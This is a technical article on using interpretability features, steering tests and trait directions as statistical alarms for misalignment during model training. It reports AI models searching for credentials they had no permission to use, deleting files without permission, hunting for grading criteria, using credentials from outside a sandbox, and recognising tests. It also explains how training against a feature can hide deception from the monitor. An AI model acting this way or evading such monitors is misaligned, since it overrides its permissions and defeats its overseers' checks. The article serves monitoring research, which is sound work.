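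Steering a feature can change behaviour in an unexpected direction. In one transcript, Mythos Preview was searching for login credentials it had no permission to use. Strengthening a feature for "unsafe and risky code" made it less likely to continue, because it recognised the task as unsafe and refused. Suppressing the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then did the task by ordinary means. In some other settings, moderate strengthening increased the bad action and stronger steering reduced it. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the act and its negative connotations, which lead to refusal when strong enough.

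A team that tested only one strength could therefore conclude that a feature prevents unsafe acts, even though it encourages them at lower strengths. The team should test several strengths in both directions and record what the model does when it doesn't act unsafely.

Another experiment on an earlier version of Mythos Preview combined steering with observation. The researchers cut off real coding transcripts just before the model took a destructive action, such as deleting files without permission, and let it continue. Steering towards calm or relaxed emotions made it deliberate less and take more destructive actions, while steering towards frustration or caution did the opposite. In unsteered transcripts, the positive emotion directions were also more active before destructive actions than before harmless ones. Together, these results are better evidence than either alone, because they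 show that the directions can affect the behaviour and that they also vary with it without steering.

Whole layers show a similar separation between change and importance. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, fine-tuned four models of up to 7 billion weights on six datasets covering sentiment, translation and reading comprehension. For each layer, they measured how much fine-tuning had changed the model's attention, meaning which earlier tokens it draws on at each point. They then used edge attribution patching to estimate how much each connection inside the fine-tuned model contributed to the right answer. This method removes the key information from a prompt and estimates how much the resulting change in each connection would lower the model's preference for the right answer.

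The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, which were mostly not the layers whose attention had changed most. The researchers checked the estimates by replacing the signals on the top connections, which harmed performance much more than replacing the signals on the same number of random connections. But their method identifies what the fine-tuned model needs for the task, which may not be what made it better than the original, because a layer can be essential to both versions without having changed. To find the source of an improvement, a team could copy activations from one version into the other and see which copies transfer the improvement.

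### Testing selected features on separate prompts

Steering with thousands of features takes a lot of compute, so teams often use a correlation or a probe to decide which to test. Guo and colleagues compared such scores with an estimate based on gradients, which measure how quickly the model's output *F* changes as each of its activations changes. If an intervention changes the activations *h* by Δ(*h*), its estimated effect is

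$$E\left[\Delta(h)^{\top}\,\nabla F(h)\right]$$

averaged over the prompts. One backward pass through the model per prompt, the same calculation that training uses, supplies the gradients for every feature at once.

They studied four models on eleven tasks, such as naming capitals and doing simple arithmetic, using the separate selection and evaluation prompts described earlier. In one example, Gemma 2 9B was given the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". The usual score ranked one feature first, but removing that feature hardly changed the probability of "Turkish". Removing the feature ranked 23rd raised the probability from 34.9% to 40.3%, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. The researchers chose this example after seeing the results, but their broader tests support the same conclusion.

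When the researchers ablated single features on the evaluation prompts, the gradient estimate correctly predicted whether the answer would become more or less likely in 91–97% of the cases where ablation had an effect. Probes were right in only 17–35% of those cases. They scored below chance because the researchers counted a prediction of no effect as wrong. The probes read only the last token, so they predicted no effect for any feature that was active only on earlier tokens.

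They also chose sets of up to ten features with each method and ablated them on held-out prompts. For every model and task, the sets chosen by gradient had larger average effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. They had larger effects than sets chosen by a more sophisticated score, which accounts for correlations between features, in only three of the four models. The researchers planned this comparison before running it but after seeing their overall results. Gradients are reliable only for small changes. When the researchers steered at five times a feature's highest observed activity, the gradient estimate was badly wrong for most features, so a team should use gradients to choose candidates and then run the actual intervention.

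*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* asked whether a feature has the specific effect that its label implies. The researchers labelled each feature with the next token that followed its activity unusually often, then ablated it on separate data. They compared the increase in prediction error *L* where that token came next with the increase elsewhere:

$$S = \frac{\Delta L_{\text{token}} - \Delta L_{\text{elsewhere}}}{SE}$$

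A feature passed if *S* exceeded 1.96 and ablation made the model worse at predicting the token. Each feature had up to three control features from the same layer, which were active about as often and as strongly but had different labels. Ablation tests need controls with matched activity because removing a rarely active feature will have little effect, whatever its role.

As reported earlier, 45% of the selected features passed, compared with 0.5% of the controls. The rate ranged from 24% to 58% across the four combinations of model and layer. These figures cover only 405 of the 600 selected features, mostly because the labels for the rest were too rare in the test data.

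The features that failed may still have been relevant. To check the test, the researchers ablated directions constructed from gradients to affect a particular token. In the smaller of their two models, the test detected 90% of these directions, while 40% of the selected features passed. In the larger model, ablating the constructed directions often had the wrong effect, so a feature's failure there is hard to interpret. When the researchers activated features in places where they were normally inactive, 65% passed. A team therefore needs to include a direction that it knows will work to tell whether a failed feature is irrelevant or the test is insensitive.

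### When a by-product is good enough

A team that only wants to detect a change in behaviour doesn't need to know whether the indicator causes it. Wang and colleagues trained copies of GPT-4o on mixtures of correct and incorrect data. The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the data was incorrect, while the misalignment score was still 0%. Misalignment appeared at 25% incorrect data for health advice and 75% for code. The early rise would have been just as useful as a warning if steering with the feature had not changed the model's behaviour. For detection, the indicator needs to stay steady when behaviour is unchanged and respond again in new training runs.

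A feature can pass a steering test and still be a poor detector. Anthropic changed Sonnet 4.5's behaviour by suppressing certain features, but the natural activity of those features did little to predict which answers would be misaligned. A team that wants to detect a behaviour may do better to monitor a by-product that tracks it closely than a feature that contributes to it only weakly.

If a team plans to act on the signal itself, for instance by suppressing a feature in a model it releases, it needs a signal that helps cause the behaviour. Suppressing a by-product would remove the warning but leave the behaviour in place. Claims about *why* a model behaves as it does also need causal evidence, which is why Anthropic suppressed the features that had become more active in Sonnet 4.5.

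Retraining can break the link between a behaviour and an indicator that is only its by-product. An indicator's causal role may not last either, because the behaviour can return through a different mechanism, and the findings from Mythos Preview show that a feature's effect can change during training. A team that relies on a causal role should therefore repeat the steering test, with its controls, after each major round of training.

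## Using the indicator on later versions

Suppose the flattery feature has passed its test on new scenarios, and the team wants to measure it at every checkpoint of the next training run. Nobody will have time to study each reading, so the team needs a threshold for triggering an alarm. It also needs to know how often the alarm will go off when nothing is wrong.

### Setting the threshold

The threshold comes from null comparisons. If harmless retraining shifts the feature by an amount that varies in a bell shape around its average, an alarm at 2.33 standard deviations above that average will go off falsely 1% of the time. This assumes that the team knows the standard deviation exactly. With only *n* null comparisons, it should use

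$$\text{threshold} = \bar{x}_{\text{null}} + t\,s_{\text{null}}\sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n}}$$

where *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution, which allows for small samples. Ten comparisons give a threshold of 2.96 standard deviations. If the team used 2.33 anyway, its false-alarm rate would be about 2.7%.

The harmless runs should match the new run in training method, length and learning rate, since all three affect how far a metric moves. The team should also compare every checkpoint with the same reference version. If it compares each checkpoint only with the previous one, it can miss a large change that builds up in steps too small to cross the threshold.

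With a 1% false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are real depends on how many checkpoints are flattering. If 20 of 1,000 checkpoints are flattering and the indicator catches 80% of them, the team will get 16 real alarms and about 10 false ones. If only one in 1,000 is flattering, fewer than one alarm in ten will be real.

The team should decide in advance what to do when the indicator raises an alarm. A sensible first step is to measure the same checkpoint again on fresh prompts, which takes little time and filters out alarms caused by an unlucky sample. If the reading stays high, the team can run its slower behavioural tests and have someone read the answers. Training can usually continue in the meantime, but the release should wait.

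### Fifty checks

If a run has 50 checkpoints and each check has a 1% false-alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.99^{50} \approx 0.39$$

provided the checks are independent. A team that watches 20 indicators makes 1,000 checks and should expect ten false alarms per run.

The team could apply a Bonferroni correction, setting the false-alarm rate for each of the 50 checks at 0.1% to keep the chance of any false alarm below 5%. The threshold rises from 2.33 to 3.09 standard deviations. If flattery shifts the feature by three standard deviations, the chance of catching it at any one checkpoint falls from 75% to 46%.

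A sequential test also keeps the total fixed, but it accumulates evidence from one check to the next. One version works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at fair odds, that something has changed. If nothing has changed, no strategy makes money on average, and a theorem called Ville's inequality limits the chance of ever reaching $20 to 1 in 20. A team that raises the alarm at $20 therefore has at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, however many checks it makes. After each check, the gambler's money *M* becomes

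$$M_t = M_{t-1} \times e^{\,\delta z_t - \delta^2/2}$$

where *z* is the reading in standard deviations from the null average, and δ is the size of shift the team wants to catch. With δ = 1, a reading of 2 multiplies the money by 4.5, and a reading of 0 multiplies it by 0.6.

The advantage is greatest for small, lasting changes. After a shift of one standard deviation, the gambler reaches $20 in about six checks. An alarm set at 3.09 standard deviations would need about 55 checks on average to detect the same shift, which is more than the whole run contains.

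But if the change comes at checkpoint 30, the gambler will have lost nearly everything on the first 29 bets. The team can avoid this by splitting the dollar into 50 parts and starting a new series of bets with 2 cents at every checkpoint. The guarantee still holds, but a series must now grow 1,000-fold to reach $20, which takes about 14 checks.

The odds are fair only if earlier readings don't help to predict the next one. Checkpoints from one run don't meet this condition, because each inherits the weights of the last. A harmless quirk at checkpoint 10 will probably still be there at checkpoint 11, and the test would count it repeatedly. Sequential tests are better suited to checking a supposedly unchanged model every day with new prompts.

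The team can treat each training run as one observation. It records the highest reading in each of 19 harmless runs and raises the alarm only if the new run's highest reading exceeds all 19. If the new run is also harmless, the chance of an alarm is at most 1 in 20, no matter how similar its checkpoints are.

### Monitoring seven traits during training

The most thorough test of such an alarm is *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, a study of four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The researchers chose seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence. For each trait, they wrote five system prompts that expressed it and five that contradicted it, and paired each prompt with 30 questions. They then computed the average activation for each set of prompts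 and used the difference between the two as the trait's direction.

The researchers ran the 115 neutral prompts every ten training steps and measured how far the model's average activation had moved along each of the seven directions. The prompts cover technical, emotional, ethical and other subjects without mentioning the traits. For each model, the researchers then trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the share of misaligned answers from these seven measurements. They called a checkpoint dangerous if GPT-4o judged more than 6% of its answers misaligned.

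They fitted the monitors on training runs that used four datasets, including insecure code, bad medical advice and ordinary mathematics. They tested the monitors on 36 runs that used three other datasets. These runs produced 468 checkpoints, 217 of them dangerous. The table compares the seven traits with other inputs to the same kind of monitor.

| Input to the monitor | Dangerous checkpoints missed | False alarms on safe checkpoints |
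|---|---|---|
| Seven alignment traits | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| One "evil persona" direction | 3.7% | 25.5% |
| Seven main directions of change in the activations | 18.0% | 2.0% |
| Distance along the main axis of trait drift | 18.9% | 4.8% |
| Overall size of the change in activations | 24.0% | 2.0% |
| 256 SAE features | 31.8% | 19.9% |
| Training loss | 47.0% | 15.9% |

The choice of traits mattered. Seven style directions, such as humour and formality, missed 36.9% of the dangerous checkpoints, and seven random directions missed 43.9%. The statistical model mattered too. A simple linear model with the alignment traits missed 16.6% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 21.1% of the safe ones.

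The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs in general. SAEs normally have more features than there are numbers in each activation, but this dictionary had only 256 features for activations of at least 3,584 numbers. Each model also had only 156 checkpoints for fitting, so the monitor had more inputs than examples.

All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous. None of the 12 runs that stayed safe set off an alarm, although independent checks with a 2% false-alarm rate would have set one off in about a quarter of them. This is encouraging, but with only 12 runs, the true chance of a false alarm in a safe run could still be as high as 22%.

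The monitor gave little advance warning. It raised the alarm before the model crossed the 6% line in four of the 24 dangerous runs, at the same checkpoint in 16, and later in four. Its main benefit is that reading 115 activations takes much less work than generating and judging answers at every checkpoint.

The researchers also tested for specificity by training each model on dangerous advice about extreme sports and, separately, on a placebo of harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless version moved Llama 72% as far through trait space as the dangerous one, but the predicted misalignment was 21% as high. Across all four models, the monitors missed 6.2% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 0.9% of the safe ones.

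The tests used new datasets but the same models as the fitting. Results on other models were mixed. The monitor transferred well to Microsoft's Phi-4, which has 14 billion weights. On the 14-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5, the random forest missed every dangerous checkpoint and the linear model missed 34.5%. Refitting on Qwen's training runs reduced the misses to 16.4%.

When the researchers trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, the monitor missed more than a fifth of the dangerous checkpoints at the old threshold. It still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of at least 0.92, so a new threshold might fix this. A team that adopts this method should therefore calibrate it separately for each model and training method, using data that includes some dangerous training runs. When the researchers removed from the fitting data nearly all the datasets that had made the models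 misaligned, the miss rate rose to 68%. Refitting did not produce a reliable monitor for models that were already misaligned when training began.

### Monitoring Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic watched for a wider range of problems while training Claude Mythos Preview with reinforcement learning. The monitoring worked as follows:

1. The researchers listed concepts in advance, including deception, unsafe behaviour, evaluation awareness, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). An automated pipeline built pairs of contrasting texts to find SAE features for each concept. They later added features that they had noticed in individual transcripts.
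2. They periodically sampled transcripts from training and recorded each feature's highest activity in each one.
3. They flagged a transcript if that value reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set.
4. Claude sorted the flagged transcripts into groups. The pipeline removed groups where the feature was active for a dull reason, such as the model reading about deception or writing a deceptive character.
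5. The pipeline filtered the remaining groups for notable or concerning behaviour, and people reviewed the worst.

In one flagged transcript, a "strategic manipulation" feature was active while the model searched the file system for its grading criteria, which it eventually found. In another, a bug had left the training environment without its tool for deleting files, so the model emptied the files instead. A feature for guilt and shame became active as it planned this. The workaround solved the task, but Anthropic was concerned that rewarding it might teach the model to ignore restrictions it represents as moral.

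The 99th-percentile threshold is a way to choose which transcripts to read. Even if nothing changes, each feature will flag about 1% of transcripts, and 50 independent features would together flag about 39% (1 − 0.99^50). Anthropic describes useful finds but gives no error rates, so it is unclear how many flags were false alarms or how many problems were missed.

A team could turn the same data into an alarm by tracking the share of transcripts that each feature flags. A rise from 1% to 3% among 10,000 transcripts is very unlikely to be due to chance. But a feature's highest value in a transcript tends to rise with length, because the feature has more opportunities to activate in a longer text. The team should compare transcripts of similar length, or a move to longer tasks will look like a change in the model.

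Using Claude to sort Claude's transcripts carries another risk. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, an outside critique of a later Anthropic report, warns that evaluators from the same model family may agree because they share assumptions. If Claude regards some kind of manipulation as normal, it may put those transcripts in an uninteresting group that nobody reads. People can check for this by reading a random sample of transcripts from the discarded groups.

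### Training against an indicator

Anthropic fixed some of the training problems that the monitoring exposed, but says it never used the features' activity as a direct training signal. Doing so would be tempting. If a feature tracks deception, a developer could penalise the model whenever the feature is active:

$$\text{loss} = \text{task loss} + \lambda \times \text{feature activity}$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Training can lower this loss by making the model less deceptive, or by changing how the model represents deception so that the feature no longer responds. If deception still earns a high score on the task, the second change avoids the penalty without lowering that score. An activation contains thousands of numbers and the feature measures only one direction in that space, so training can easily move the information to other directions. The feature's activation would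 then stay low whether or not the model was deceptive.

Penalising a feature that helps cause deception might reduce deception, at least at first. But the team could no longer use that feature to check whether deception had fallen, and Anthropic reports no experiment on how quickly the feature would stop indicating deception.

Using the indicator to choose between models has a weaker version of the same effect. If a team trains ten equally flattering models and releases the one with the lowest reading, that reading will be about 1.5 standard deviations too low by chance. Repairing a faulty training environment is safer, because it removes the reward for the bad behaviour without targeting the feature. The team can also keep a second indicator that it doesn't use to train or choose models, and check whether the two still agree.

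### Tests that the model recognises

An indicator can lose its value even if nobody trains against it. If a later version of the model recognises the team's prompts as a test, the indicator will show how the model behaves when tested and may miss changes in its behaviour elsewhere.

This problem has grown in recent Claude models. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 remarked on being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Anthropic also reports significant rates of evaluation awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which the model does not always put into words, and has introduced more detailed measurements of it.

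Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test of the latest release in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, down from 21% for Mythos 5.1. But it also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, so the drop may reflect a real improvement, a better ability to spot tests, or both. Anthropic says the suspicion makes behaviour in real settings harder to predict. The company also relies on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, outside testing and interpretability.

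One newer tool is meant to detect a model's unspoken awareness of being tested directly from its activations. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* describes a pair of models. One translates an activation into English text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. According to the blog post *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, these descriptions mentioned an evaluation on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and on under 1% of real conversations. The two sets differ in many ways besides whether they are tests, and Anthropic warns that the descriptions can include invented details. Still, a team can use this gap to decide when to replace a set of prompts, ideally with prompts adapted from real use.

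Monitoring can also miss problems that come to light in other ways. With Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing incidents during cybersecurity evaluations, and it kept the estimate at "low" for Claude Opus 5.5. After incidents like these, a team should check what its indicators showed at the time.

### Dictionaries that go out of date

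A frozen SAE fits a model less well as the model changes. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) tracked this over five generations of two small models, Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. They trained each generation only on text that the previous one had written, and trained a second series on the same amount of real text for comparison.

The original SAE became steadily worse at reconstructing the activations of models trained on their own output. In Gemma, reconstruction of the early layer stayed almost stable, while that of the late layer deteriorated most. Retraining the SAE on each new generation restored nearly all of the reconstruction quality. In Pythia, however, the few best features still carried less information about a concept than before, a lasting loss that Gemma did not show. The whole Pythia dictionary carried about as much as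 before, so the information had spread over more features.

Gupte and colleagues use a simplified model to explain how good reconstruction can hide this. Suppose flattery used to activate feature A at 1.0 and feature B at 0. If retraining turns both directions by 45 degrees, flattery will activate each feature at about 0.7. The SAE will reconstruct the activation as well as before, but an alarm set at 0.9 on feature A won't go off.

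These results don't show how quickly an SAE goes out of date in ordinary use. Developers rarely train a model only on its own output, and doing so here left Pythia much worse at predicting real text. The researchers report the damage relative to the models trained on real text, which subtracts out any damage from ordinary training. They also trained each series only once.

### Saturation and signs of decay

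An indicator also stops being useful when it reaches its limit. In the trait-space study, activations drifted for roughly 60 steps under LoRA but reached their full distance within 10 steps under full fine-tuning. After that, distance no longer showed how far the misalignment had gone.

When the indicator raises no alarm, the model may be fine or the indicator may have failed. To tell which, the team needs to test the indicator on models whose behaviour it already knows. It can briefly train some copies of each new version to flatter users and check that the indicator raises an alarm, and train other copies on harmless data and check that it does not.

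| Check | Example of a warning sign | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless copies | At least 6 alarms in 200 independent readings, where a 1% rate predicts 2 | Set a new threshold |
| Flattering copies | Alarms on 14 or fewer of 20, when the indicator used to catch 90% | Refit the indicator |
| SAE reconstruction | A clearly larger error on the new version than on the old | Retrain the SAE, then repeat both checks above |
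| Test prompts | The model identifies them as tests much more often than it does real requests | Write new prompts |
| Readings near a limit | Most versions score close to the maximum | Use harder prompts or a finer scale |

If the indicator is still working normally, each of the first two signs would appear less than 2% of the time. The other thresholds depend on the metric, so the team should set them when it first adopts the indicator.

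The team should repeat the whole search if these repairs fail, or if users report flattery that the alarm missed. It should also do so after a change of architecture or starting model, since an old feature may have no counterpart in the new model. A new training method requires at least new null comparisons. A fresh search at each major release is worthwhile even without a warning sign, because the deliberately trained copies only show the kinds of flattery the team already knows about.

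If the team repeats the search, it should use new exploratory and confirmation prompts, because it has probably consulted the old ones many times. It should also run the old indicator alongside the replacement for a few versions, so that it doesn't mistake a jump in the readings caused by the switch for a change in the model.
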